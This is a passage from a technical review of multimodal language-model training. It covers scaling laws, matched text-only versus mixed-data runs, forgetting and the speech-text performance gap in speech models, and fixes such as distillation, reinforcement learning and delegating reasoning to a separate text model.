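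Ma and Narayanan therefore split the loss that depends on data into four parts: what can be learned from either modality, from only the first, from only the second, and only from both together. Each part shrinks as the model gets more of the relevant data, and for the fourth part only paired data counts. The fourth part also starts to shrink late. The model needed about 2,900 different pairs, shown about 40,000 times in total, before it began to learn the sum, which requires both modalities. When all the pairs came first, the model learned the sum and then forgot it while training on unpaired data.

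Sarcasm is a similar problem for a voice model, because neither the words "great, thanks" nor a flat tone is enough on its own to identify it. If the threshold also exists in large generative models, a developer could add a lot of speech and text to the training data without the model learning to combine them.

The 2023 law has no such threshold, and its synergy constant does not depend on pairing. Ma and Narayanan added a pairing term to that law, then used both laws to predict the loss with fully paired data from runs in which less than half the data was paired. The average error was 10.4% for the extended 2023 law and 3.2% for the best version of their own. They had tried 16 versions on the same tests, so the 3.2% is probably too low, but most of the others also beat the older law. The errors were much closer when predicting the effect of more data, at 5.1% for the extended 2023 law and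 4.5% for theirs.

Aghajanyan and colleagues use "synergy" for any case in which a joint model beats the average of separate ones, while Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for information that requires both modalities. Aghajanyan and colleagues took their speech and text from separate collections, so the gain at 30 billion parameters probably came from what a model can learn from either modality, such as common patterns of language. Ma and Narayanan tested only classifiers and fitted their law at one model size per task, so it may not hold for models that generate speech.

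### When to add images to a text run

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* covers both joint training and adding images later with one formula for the text loss:

L = L₀ + A / D^α + B × Φ × kR / (kR + 1 − R).

R is the share of captioned-image tokens in the mixture once images are added. D is the total number of tokens, with each captioned-image token counted as 0.44 of a text token. The last term is the penalty for moving away from ordinary text. Φ grows from 0 towards 1 as training on the mixture continues. The fitted values are B = 0.741 and k = 0.105.

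With a fixed amount of text and images, adding the images later makes them a larger share of the remaining training data. In the researchers' test on a 300-million-parameter model, mixing from the start gave R = 0.45, and adding the images after 24,000 steps gave R = 0.78. The formula predicts that this delay would raise the final text loss by about 0.13. The measured increase was 0.125, from 3.410 to 3.534. When the images were added only after all the text, the text loss reached 6.31, a collapse that the formula does not cover.

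Waiting lowered the loss on captions, but this benefit shrank as models grew. Between the same two schedules, the reduction was 0.100 in the 300-million-parameter model and 0.063 in one with a billion parameters. The text penalty was about the same in both, at 0.125 and 0.133, and the researchers found it practically independent of size across models of up to 3.5 billion parameters.

In the 2023 law, by contrast, part of the competition disappears as models grow. That law compares joint models with separate ones, while the newer law compares schedules for the same data, so they measure slightly different things. Some of the text penalty also probably comes from the wording of the captions, which differs from ordinary prose however large the model is. With equal amounts of text and image data, the formula's eventual penalty is about 0.07 for captioned images but 0.03 for web pages with their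 pictures in place.

### Why average loss can miss a rare failure

All of these laws predict an average, which can hide opposite effects on different tasks. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text made images harder to learn overall (a coefficient of −0.58). When they refitted the law separately for two tasks, they found that text helped the model understand images (+0.40) but made generating them harder (−0.72). Lower loss also does not guarantee better answers. In the study of when to add images, the schedules with the lowest caption loss did not consistently score higher on questions about images.

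Rare failures are even harder to detect. For example, a voice model might slip into the user's voice after the user's turn is cut off. Suppose one in 10,000 audio tokens comes at such a point, and a change in the training mixture lowers the probability of the right token there from 0.99 to 0.5. The model would then choose the wrong token at half of those points instead of 1%. The loss on those tokens would rise from 0.01 to 0.69, but the average loss over all audio tokens would rise by only 0.00007.

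Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by up to 0.3%, which is about 0.015 for audio. That is roughly 200 times the effect of mimicry on the loss, so a 50-fold increase in mimicry could go undetected amid the variation between runs. The average loss could also rise noticeably without any change in mimicry, if the model became less accurate at predicting background hiss. A scaling law for mimicry would require counting how often it occurs in models of different sizes and training mixtures, which none of these studies did.

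## Matched training runs: text only against mixed data

Comparing matched text-only and mixed models tests the effect of mixed training more directly than fitting a scaling law does. Four studies from 2026 come close to such a match, all with images rather than speech. In the three larger studies, adding images barely changed average performance on text. In the smallest, mixed training clearly lowered scores on a grammar test, but a control without images suggests that much of the loss came from changes to the training text.

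### What a fair comparison holds equal

A model's text scores depend on its size, how much text it was trained on and how many times training updated its weights. Adding images makes it hard to keep all three equal. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, each update uses about 8.4 million tokens. The text-only model trains on 250 billion tokens in about 29,800 updates, while a model that adds 75 billion multimodal tokens needs about 38,700, which is 30% more. Shrinking the whole mixture to 250 billion tokens would equalise the amount of computation, but the mixed model would then train on 23% less text.

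The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can also spoil a comparison. Many developers lower it gradually until training ends, so a longer run trains on the same text at a different rate. The researchers avoided this by holding the rate constant after a short warm-up.

Finally, repeated runs differ by chance, so a gap of half a point between one text-only model and one mixed model may mean nothing.

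### Adding images to the same text

The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent, trained models of six sizes and tested each on 16 text benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. One benchmark, SpatialEval, contains questions about mazes and maps described in words. The table compares the text-only models with those trained on the most image data. Sizes count only the parameters active for each token.

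| Model size | Average of 16 tests, text only | Average of 16 tests, with images | SpatialEval, text only | SpatialEval, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 41.4 |

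The mixed-data models have a slightly lower overall average than the text-only models at four sizes and a slightly higher one at two. At 3 billion parameters, models trained with 25 and 50 billion multimodal tokens scored 45.5 and 45.2, so doubling the multimodal data changed the average only slightly.

These results are good evidence against general damage to text ability, but the runs are not perfectly matched. The mixed models also learned to predict the captions and web text in the multimodal data, and those extra words and training updates could have offset some harm from the images.

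They also cost computing power. Let r be the number of multimodal tokens per text token. The researchers estimated how much total computing a mixed run needs to reach the same text loss as a text-only run:

C(mixed) = (1 + r) × Γ × C(text only).

Γ is the computing the mixed run uses on text, as a share of what the text-only run needs. With r at 0.3, Γ was 0.899, so the mixed run needed about 10% less computing on text. But it also had to process the multimodal data, which brought its total computing to 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169 times that of the text-only run, or 16.9% more. With r at 0.1 and 0.2, the totals were 4.7% and 9.8% higher.

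Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the average. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 3-billion-parameter text-only model scored 45.0 at the end of training and the mixed model scored 40.8. Shortly before the end, the mixed model was ahead, 43.7 to 39.8. A gap of four points on one benchmark is therefore too unstable to show that images damaged reasoning.

The researchers report that training on images helps text-only spatial reasoning more as models get larger, based on two SpatialEval tasks, one about mazes and one about maps. On the full benchmark, the mixed models lead at five of the six sizes, but their lead is 9.1 points at 590 million parameters, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion. The benefit seems real, but it is uncertain whether it grows with model size.

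### Varying the amounts of text and images

Tong and colleagues trained models on combinations of images and web text, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. They measured text performance by perplexity, which is exp(L) for an average loss L per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on held-out web text but slightly worsened it on Notes, the less familiar collection on which the larger mixed runs had also done worse. A developer who tested only on familiar web text would miss this small decline. The grid can't show whether the images or their captions caused it, because they were added together.

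Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved image generation. The benefit went mostly from text to images. One likely reason is that the image tests start from written prompts, so a model that understands the prompt better generates better images.

Two of their other experiments give clearer evidence of competition inside the network. In the first, the researchers kept the data the same but rebalanced the text and image losses during training. With their preferred image encoder, the score for following image prompts rose from 0.570 to 0.612, while text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36. Two other encoders showed the same trade-off. Captions cannot explain it, because both versions trained on the same ones. But the effect was small, as the change in perplexity equals a rise of only about 0.02 in the text loss.

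In the second experiment, using separate feed-forward layers for text and images improved text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, reducing the loss by about 0.05. Each token still used the same amount of computing, but the network had more parameters in total. This fits the idea that text and images compete for limited capacity, and suggests that developers can reduce some of that competition through model design.

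At a larger computing budget, the remaining difference was small and its direction varied. In ordinary networks with separate feed-forward layers, the mixed model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, slightly better than the text-only model's 13.6. In mixture-of-experts networks, the mixed model was slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0. These results don't support a general claim that images help or harm text.

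### Replacing the images with padding

A model trained only on text differs from one trained on mixed data in several ways besides the images, including the captions and the number of updates. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, removed these differences by giving both models the mixed data and hiding the images from one of them. For that model, a fixed, meaningless vector (padding) replaces each piece of an image. Both models train on the same words in the same order, with the same number of parameters and updates, so only the content of the images differs.

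The team includes three of the researchers behind *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* and uses the same six model sizes, with 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. The two studies therefore support each other less than independent studies would.

To compare the models, Wu and colleagues calculated

Δ = (L(padding) − L(images)) / L(images),

where L is the loss on the same kind of data. A positive Δ means that seeing the images helped. On ordinary text, Δ ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%. If the text loss were 2.5, even the largest of these differences would be only about 0.003. Average scores on 15 general language tests were also closely matched.

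On the text that accompanies images, the models with real images had a lower loss at every computing budget, and Δ grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% as the budget increased. The models therefore learned a good deal about captions from the images, so ignoring the images can't explain why their predictions of ordinary text barely changed.

This is the strongest evidence here that image content itself does not damage a model's general handling of text. It cannot show whether captions do harm, because both versions were trained on them. It also covers only one mixture, and the researchers caution that their fits do not show whether repeated runs would give the same result.

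Training with images did improve the models' scores on spatial problems written entirely in words. Across 15 spatial benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.25% with images and 39.87% with padding. The advantage again varied unevenly with model size, at 3.6 points for the 128-million-parameter model but only about 1.2 for the 590- and 874-million-parameter models. Both versions had the same text and the same number of updates, so differences in text or number of updates can't explain the advantage.

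One of the benchmarks, Blocksworld, also shows a change in the kind of mistake. The model reads a description of some blocks and has to list the moves that will stack them in a given order. It may not pick up a block that has another on top. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 27.6% of the problems with images and 21.0% with padding. Its wrong answers differed more sharply:

| First thing wrong with the plan | Trained with images | Trained with padding |
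|---|---|---|
| A move breaks the rules of the puzzle | 882 plans | 427 plans |
| Every move is legal, but the blocks end up in the wrong arrangement | 523 plans | 1,121 plans |

The model trained with images broke the rules about twice as often as the padding model, even though it solved more problems. It often stacked one block on another too early and then tried to move the block underneath. The padding model more often ended its plans too early. Of its legal but unsuccessful plans, 73.4% had fewer moves than the puzzle requires, compared with 44.2% for the model trained with images.

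Longer plans have more chances to include an illegal move, which may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that images helped the model work out the target arrangement or the order of moves, but that it still had difficulty carrying out the moves correctly. Whatever the cause, training on images changed how the model failed at a task without images, and its average language score did not reflect the change.

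### When captions replace part of the text

*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), the smallest study, found a clear loss. It used data from BabyLM, a research competition that limits models to about as many words as a child might hear. The text-only models trained on 100 million words, while the mixed models trained on 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions, with one vector for each image. Each model went through its data repeatedly, for a total of a billion words.

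The researchers tested grammar with BLiMP, which presents pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of them grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They trained each main version three times and averaged the scores:

| Network | Text only | Text, captions and images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 75.2% | 71.4% | −3.8 |
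| 24 layers | 73.8% | 71.0% | −2.9 |
| 48 layers | 70.8% | 68.6% | −2.2 |
| 12 layers, applied four times | 76.2% | 72.3% | −3.9 |

The last row shows a looped network, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. Hotta and colleagues wondered whether more processing would help a model combine words and images, but the looped network lost about as much as the ordinary one.

The training of the mixed models differed from that of the text-only ones in much more than the addition of images. Captions replaced half of the ordinary text, so the mixed models trained on less of it, with more repetition. The researchers also kept the first half of the text collection in stored order instead of taking a random sample, which raised the share of conversations with children from 28.4% to 56.8% and entirely removed film subtitles, Simple Wikipedia and a set of telephone calls. Captions also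 took up separate, shorter sequences, so the mixed runs needed about twice as many updates to cover the same number of words (13,895 compared with 6,827 in one pair of runs).

To find out how much the images mattered, the researchers trained the looped network on the same text and captions, with the same batches, but without the images. This supplies the kind of control that Tong and colleagues' comparison of captioned images and video lacked. The total change then splits into two parts:

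mixed − text only = (no images − text only) + (mixed − no images)

−3.86 = −5.71 + 1.85.

Without the images, the model scored 5.71 points below the text-only version. Adding the images recovered 1.85 points on average. Since the drop was larger without images, the changed text and batching must account for much of it.

The 1.85-point recovery has a 95% confidence interval of −1.67 to 5.37, so the images may have helped considerably, done nothing or done slight harm. The control also doesn't separate the effect of losing ordinary text from the effects of changing its sources, adding captions and training for extra updates. A run with a random half of the original text would show how much the change in sources mattered.

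The drop in scores shrinks as ordinary networks get deeper, as one would expect if words and images were competing for limited capacity. But the deeper models also started with lower scores, which Hotta and colleagues point out may partly explain their smaller drops.

This study's results seem to conflict with those of the larger ones because the studies tested different things. The models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* kept all their text and received images as well. Hotta and colleagues' models had little text to begin with and gave up half of it to make room for captions. Together, the results suggest that the effect of mixed training on written language depends heavily on what happens to the text in the training data. A developer who keeps enough varied text can apparently add images with little loss in average text performance.

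### Whether speech would behave the same way

None of these four studies trained a model on speech, which may affect models differently. In the two studies with Tencent researchers, the models read images but never learned to generate them, because the loss covered only text tokens. A speech-to-speech model also has to predict sound, so the shared weights must learn another task. Tong and colleagues' models did learn to generate images, and their text got slightly worse when the image loss had more weight relative to the text loss. Learning to generate speech might have a similar effect.

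Speech also takes many more steps than text. Moshi's 7 million hours of audio, at 12.5 steps a second, come to 315 billion steps, more than all the text tokens in the padding study. Multimodal data made up less than a quarter of that study's total, so its results may not hold for a model that learns mainly from sound.

Speech might also help with text in ways that images can't, because recordings contain language. But spoken sentences are often unfinished or repetitive, and their transcripts can include a speech recogniser's mistakes. Adding these transcripts would change the training text, just as adding captions does. Scaling laws do not establish whether speech helps text. Khandelwal and colleagues could not tell whether audio helps or harms it, and the competition barrier for speech and text is far above the 3 billion active parameters of the largest models in the padding study.

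Alibaba claimed in 2025 that its model Qwen3-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video, performs no worse than single-modality versions. This is the most relevant claim for voice assistants because it includes sound, but it comes from the model's developer and concerns benchmark performance. As the Blocksworld plans show, equal scores would not mean that the models make the same mistakes. They also would not rule out strange voices or unwanted music from a model that produces speech.

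Researchers could adapt the padding method to speech by training three versions of one model on the same text and transcripts:

1. The first has padding wherever the sound would be.
2. The second receives the real sound but does not learn to predict it.
3. The third receives the real sound and learns to predict it.

A difference in text ability between the first two models would come from training on speech input, and a difference between the last two would come from training to produce speech. All three would need the same number of updates, and each would need several runs to separate a small effect from chance.

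### Rare failures and average scores

The benchmarks in these studies would miss many of the failures that users notice. For multiple-choice questions, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* took the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. BLiMP likewise compares two prewritten sentences. The model doesn't write anything in either case, so it can't change the subject, fall into a loop or produce gibberish. Other tests, such as coding and mathematics, do require the model to write, but they count a bizarre answer the same as an ordinary mistake.

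The models had also not gone through post-training, which might remove a problem that began in pre-training or create one that these comparisons could not have detected. None of the models could speak, so the results provide no direct evidence about voice mimicry.

Matched models could still be useful for studying rare failures in text. Researchers could let each one write freely in response to the same prompts and count the replies that go badly off topic. They would need a great many replies. Suppose that the text-only model fails at a rate λ and the mixed model at twice that rate. For a standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model would have to produce about

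n = 23.5 / λ

replies. If λ is one in 10,000, that means 235,000 replies from each model. By contrast, the tower-building part of the Blocksworld test has only 491 problems.

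## Before and after: adding speech or images to a trained language model

Most voice models began as text models, so researchers can use the original text model as a baseline instead of training a matched model from scratch. These comparisons cover speech, which the matched runs did not. But they are less controlled, because a developer who adds speech usually also changes the rest of the training data and the style of the replies.

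### Forgetting and the performance gap

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, tested open speech models and the text models behind them on VoiceBench, a set of seven tests with every question in written and spoken form. They compared three scores: T1 for the text model on written questions, T2 for the speech model on the same written questions, and T3 for the speech model on the spoken ones. The total loss splits into two parts:

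T1 − T3 = (T1 − T2) + (T2 − T3).

T1 − T2 measures catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it learns from new data. T2 − T3 is the performance gap, the difference between a model's scores when it gets the same questions as text and as speech.

For Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model from Alibaba, the average fell by 7.73 points, 4.21 from forgetting and 3.52 from the performance gap. All seven tests in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100, and a negative loss is an improvement.

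| Test | Text model, written (T1) | Speech model, written (T2) | Speech model, spoken (T3) | Forgetting | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 96.80 | 92.20 | 92.00 | 4.60 | 0.20 |
| Everyday questions | 89.00 | 84.80 | 79.60 | 4.20 | 5.20 |
| Factual questions | 68.45 | 61.39 | 58.23 | 7.06 | 3.16 |
| Academic multiple choice | 71.65 | 67.94 | 61.51 | 3.71 | 6.43 |
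| Elementary science | 83.74 | 84.40 | 81.09 | −0.66 | 3.31 |
| Following instructions | 71.15 | 59.70 | 53.33 | 11.45 | 6.37 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 98.85 | 99.80 | 99.80 | −0.95 | 0.00 |
| Average | 82.81 | 78.60 | 75.08 | 4.21 | 3.52 |

Forgetting was worst on the instruction-following test. This test checks the form of a reply, such as whether it keeps to a word limit, so a model that has learned to reply in short spoken sentences could fail it without losing any knowledge. T1 − T2 includes the effect of everything Alibaba changed between the two models, including the post-training examples, so it may overstate the effect of speech. The small gain in elementary science is three more correct answers out of 455.

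Models with similar amounts of forgetting can have very different performance gaps. MiniCPM-o 2.6 lost 8.04 points to forgetting and 3.73 to the performance gap. LLaMA-Omni lost 7.17 points to forgetting and another 36.75 to the gap. Its gap would be about 28 points without the refusal test, where its score fell sharply on speech.

The most informative case is Freeze-Omni, whose developers froze the language model and trained only the parts around it, so the language model can't have forgotten anything. Freeze-Omni still scored only 54.72 on spoken questions, while the text model scored 79.14 on written ones. A voice model can therefore perform far worse than the text model it was built on, even when speech training leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

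### Which weights matter for text

A different team, Wang, Zheng and colleagues, tried to find out which changes to LLaMA-Omni's weights caused its forgetting. They defined the importance of a weight θᵢ as the change in the loss when that weight becomes zero:

Iᵢ = |L(θ) − L(θ with θᵢ = 0)|.

Removing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the change from the gradient gᵢ:

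Iᵢ ≈ |gᵢ × θᵢ|.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, for example, has an importance of 0.01. To check the estimate, the researchers set 3% of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights to zero and measured its perplexity on text. Removing the least important 3% raised perplexity from 3.12 to 3.19, and removing a random 3% raised it to 5.47. Removing the most important 3% raised it to about 260,000, so the estimate identifies weights that the model depends on.

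Wang, Zheng and colleagues then compared how important each layer was for text before and after speech training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the peak in importance moved from the later-middle layers to much earlier ones. The 8-billion-parameter model kept roughly the same pattern, but importance fell in every layer. They consider this shift the main mechanism of forgetting.

Their results raise doubts about that. The smaller model had the more severe shift but forgot less. It lost 0.7 and 2.4 points on two sets of written questions, while the larger model lost 4.7 and 3.0. Importance may also have fallen throughout the larger model for another reason. The researchers calculated it on a sample of the training data, and training tends to shrink the gradients on such data, so importance could fall in every layer without any forgetting.

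The researchers tried two ways of protecting the important weights. One was to slow down learning in the layers that matter most for text:

rate(i) = 1 − 0.4 × (I(i) − I_min) / (I_max − I_min),

where I(i) is the total importance of layer i. The most important layer learns at 60% of the normal rate and the least important at the full rate.

The other was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original matrix of weights W fixed and learns a correction to it. Apart from a scaling factor, the new matrix is

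W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers expected this to suit language models because the important weights cluster in particular rows and columns.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Written questions | Spoken questions |
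|---|---|---|
| None (original text model) | 58.7% | n/a |
| All weights | 55.7% | 38.7% |
| Slower learning in important layers | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 56.7% | 42.9% |
| LoRA, rank 24 | 54.7% | 40.1% |

Slower learning restored 1.9 of the three lost points. LoRA at rank 16 restored one point and helped more with speech, but at rank 24 it did worse on written questions than training all the weights, so LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it knows. Even the model that did best on spoken questions scored 13.8 points lower on them than on the written versions, so protecting a model's knowledge evidently leaves most of the gap between speech and text.

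### Teaching a Basque model to read images

Adding images can also cause forgetting. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further in Basque. They attached an image encoder and trained a connector between it and the frozen language model, then trained the connector and the language model together on about 145,000 questions and answers about images. The resulting models did worse than the originals on a Basque trivia quiz without images.

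The researchers next mixed in 29,000 text-only examples, which made up 17% of the training data. This reduced the loss on the quiz, but the loss was still considerable, especially for Latxa. They suspect they added too little text, since an earlier project had dealt with the problem by adding text-only data. The examples came from a collection built for Latxa's own training, so for Latxa the method was close to experience replay, which mixes some of a model's old training data into the new.

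Training on Basque text without images also made a Llama-based model much better at answering Basque questions about images, even though the only image questions it had seen were in English.

Another of their comparisons suggests that a drop in performance need not come from the added modality itself. They kept the same images and questions but varied the share of text in Basque and in English. When all of the text was in Basque, the models became much worse at answering English questions about images, and keeping 20% in English prevented most of the drop. Since the images were the same, the language of the examples must have caused it. Some of the drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because the test looked for an English word in the reply, so a model that answered correctly in Basque would usually fail.

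### Keeping track of who said what

The performance gap varies widely between tasks. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal four sets of 250 questions, both as text and as synthesised speech. One set, "web of lies", consists of questions about chains of claims, such as "Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann lies. Cara says Bob tells the truth. Does Cara tell the truth?"

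Qwen2.5-Omni answered 86.8% of these questions correctly in writing and 52.8% in speech, where guessing would give 50%. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 91.6% in writing and 50.8% in speech. On the other three tasks, the gap was below 8 points, and scores were sometimes higher in speech.

Hsu and colleagues describe this as a failure of entity binding, meaning the model loses track of which claim belongs to which person. They wrote a prompt telling the model to list the people, write down each claim, work through the claims in order and then answer. On spoken questions, this raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 16.4 points and Phi-4-Multimodal's by 24.4. Just telling Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.4 points. Allowing longer replies without new instructions barely changed either model's overall score on speech.

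Misheard names probably explain little of the gap. Replacing every name in the written questions with a random string lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 3.6 points. The model also solved a spoken puzzle even though it wrote "Ka" as "Cass" and "Inga" as "Ignatia". But random strings may not reproduce cases where the model hears the same name in two different ways.

The researchers blame the speech encoder, which shortens the sound sequence by merging neighbouring stretches and may blur the boundaries between words. They did not test this by changing the encoder. The prompt worked, which suggests that the encoder keeps much of the information, since a model can't write down claims that its encoder has discarded.

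Phi-4-Multimodal's replies point to another cause. The model reasoned at length when questions were written, but 97% of its replies to spoken questions were under 30 characters long. It had apparently learned from its training examples to answer speech briefly, rather than being limited in what it could understand.

The prompt also affects whether the gap is concentrated in entity tracking. Hsu and colleagues wrote reasoning prompts for the other tasks too, such as one for tracking each move in a set of directions. The table gives the written score minus the spoken score, in percentage points.

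| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni, default prompt | Qwen2.5-Omni, reasoning prompt | Phi-4-Multimodal, default prompt | Phi-4-Multimodal, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of adjectives | −1.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| Following directions | −5.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 15.6 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Web of lies | 34.0 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| All four | 7.1 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

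With the default prompt, both models scored between 48% and 60% on directions and sports, whether the questions were written or spoken. These are two-choice questions, so the models were close to guessing, and their accuracy had little room to fall when the questions were spoken. The reasoning prompts raised the written scores more than the spoken ones, which widened the overall gap. The results better fit the broader description that speech hurts these models most on tasks they can solve in writing by reasoning through several steps, such as tracking people.

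### Longer sequences and different internal states

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises two proposed general causes of the gap. One is that speech sequences are long, so each part carries little meaning. The other is a representation gap, a difference between a model's internal states for the same content in two modalities. Xiang and colleagues found that the vectors for speech and text point in similar directions but differ in size.

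Hsu and colleagues' prompt can't show which of these explanations is right. Once the model has written out the claims, it can work from a short sequence of ordinary text tokens, which would help whether the problem was long sequences, unusual internal states or blurred names. The uneven results across tasks don't rule out a general cause, because two of the tasks left little room for a gap.

Slowing the recordings to half speed would be a more direct test of the length explanation. Many encoders produce a fixed number of vectors per second, so this would double the length of the sequence without changing the words. If accuracy stayed the same, length would be an unlikely cause. If accuracy fell, the researchers would also have to check that the encoder still recognised the slower speech.

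### What retraining recovers

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers. Wang, Li and colleagues used about 67,000 written and spoken questions to train Qwen2.5-Omni on the answers of its text counterpart. Its VoiceBench average rose from 75.08 to 77.19 on speech and from 78.60 to 79.86 on text. The speech gain recovered about 27% of the total loss on speech.

When the researchers trained on the spoken questions with the dataset's own answers, the speech score fell to 71.25, but it rose to 75.66 when they used the text model's answers. They suspect that learning from the dataset's answers would take a larger and more varied collection. Since the questions were the same, some of the damage that people attribute to speech training may come from the text of the answers.

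Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For a spoken question, the reward in their method, TARS, is

R = R(task) + R(states) + R(meaning).

R(task) rewards a correct answer in the right format. R(states) is higher when the hidden states resemble those for a correct answer to the written question, and R(meaning) is higher when the two answers have similar meanings. The model answers each question eight times, four from speech and four from text. TARS compares each answer only with others from the same modality, because spoken questions usually produce worse answers and most would fall below a shared average.

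The table gives average accuracy on VoiceBench's two multiple-choice tests. The Phi-4 speech model here is a larger internal version of the one Hsu and colleagues tested.

| System | Spoken questions | Written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Whisper and Qwen2.5 | 75.55% | 77.70% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.30% | 76.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after distillation | 72.87% | 76.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after TARS | 76.84% | 78.56% |
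| AlignChat, with Qwen2.5 frozen | 77.57% | 77.70% |
| Cascade: Whisper and Phi-4 | 73.40% | 79.44% |
| Phi-4 speech model | 63.23% | 78.39% |
| Phi-4 speech model after TARS | 79.80% | 83.82% |

The cascades help separate the difficulty of the recordings from the weaknesses of the speech models. The Qwen2.5 text model scored 2.15 points lower when it worked from Whisper's transcripts, while Qwen2.5-Omni, which heard the questions, was 6.40 points below the text model's score without Whisper. For Phi-4, the losses were 6.04 and 16.21 points. Bad recordings and transcription errors could account for roughly a third of the speech models' losses, if they affect a speech model as much as they affect Whisper.

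TARS reduced the gap between text and speech performance from 4.87 to 1.72 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 15.16 to 4.02 points for the Phi-4 model. Wang, Lu and colleagues report a recovery rate of 100.45% for Phi-4, which means that its speech score slightly exceeded the original text model's score. A gap remained because training had also improved Phi-4's answers to written questions. The training set was about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and the benefit may be smaller in open conversation.

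AlignChat got within 0.13 points of the text model without changing the language model's weights. Freeze-Omni also kept its language model frozen, but on the same two tests it averaged about 30% on spoken questions, while its text model averaged 75% on written ones. The two projects differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that much depends on how well the encoder and projector convert speech into input the language model can use. If a developer can nearly close the gap between speech and text without changing the language model, then the gap doesn't have to come from damage to shared weights, at least on multiple-choice questions.

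Cui and colleagues changed the input. Their model, TextPro-SLM, receives a transcript from a modified version of Whisper, preceded by a single vector that summarises how the person spoke. They report the smallest gap among the leading speech models they compared, after training the language model on only about 1,000 hours of audio. The design is close to a cascade with tone of voice added back, and it still passes on transcription errors. One vector for a whole question also can't record which word the speaker stressed, though the researchers describe another version that places several such vectors among the words.

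### Handing harder questions to a text model

OpenAI has taken a different approach with GPT-Live, which can pass difficult work to a separate model. The voice mode it replaced ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, as Willison (2026) noted at the launch, so ChatGPT's voice had fallen behind its text. With GPT-Live, OpenAI can upgrade the reasoning model without retraining the voice model. OpenAI has also extended this arrangement to outside developers, who can choose a text model such as GPT-6 Astra or one from another company (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

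The voice model itself triggers the handover of a question by generating a special marker. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, recommends that the model hand over requests that need tools or careful reasoning, answer by itself when the conversation so far provides enough information, and ask for clarification when a request is unclear.

This removes much of the cost of forgetting for the questions that GPT-Live passes on. The second model has its own weights, which GPT-Live's training can't have weakened, and it works from text, so the speech-text gap affects its reasoning less. Let d be the share of hard questions that the voice model hands over, k the probability that the question and answer both survive the exchange, b the text model's accuracy, and v the voice model's own accuracy. The share of correct answers is then about

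d × k × b + (1 − d) × v.

Suppose that b is 90%, v is 60% and k is 95%. If the voice model hands over 90% of hard questions, the user gets a correct answer about 83% of the time. If it hands over half, the figure falls to about 73%.

The voice model has to recognise when a question is hard, but some hard questions are short and sound simple. A web-of-lies puzzle takes a few seconds to read aloud, and a voice model that answers it immediately may do no better than guessing. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 July 2025, so if it answers a question about later events without help, the answer may be out of date.

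Errors can also enter as requests and answers pass between the voice model and the text model. In one set-up, the developer's program writes the request to the text model from transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes. The transcripts would also usually lose a sarcastic tone. The voice model then paraphrases the answer instead of reading it out, and could change a number or drop a condition.

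Speech and background work also run independently, so GPT-Live may say it is checking something when no check has begun, and interrupting it does not cancel work already under way. The voice model still produces all the sound, so delegating the reasoning does not reduce mimicry or unwanted music.

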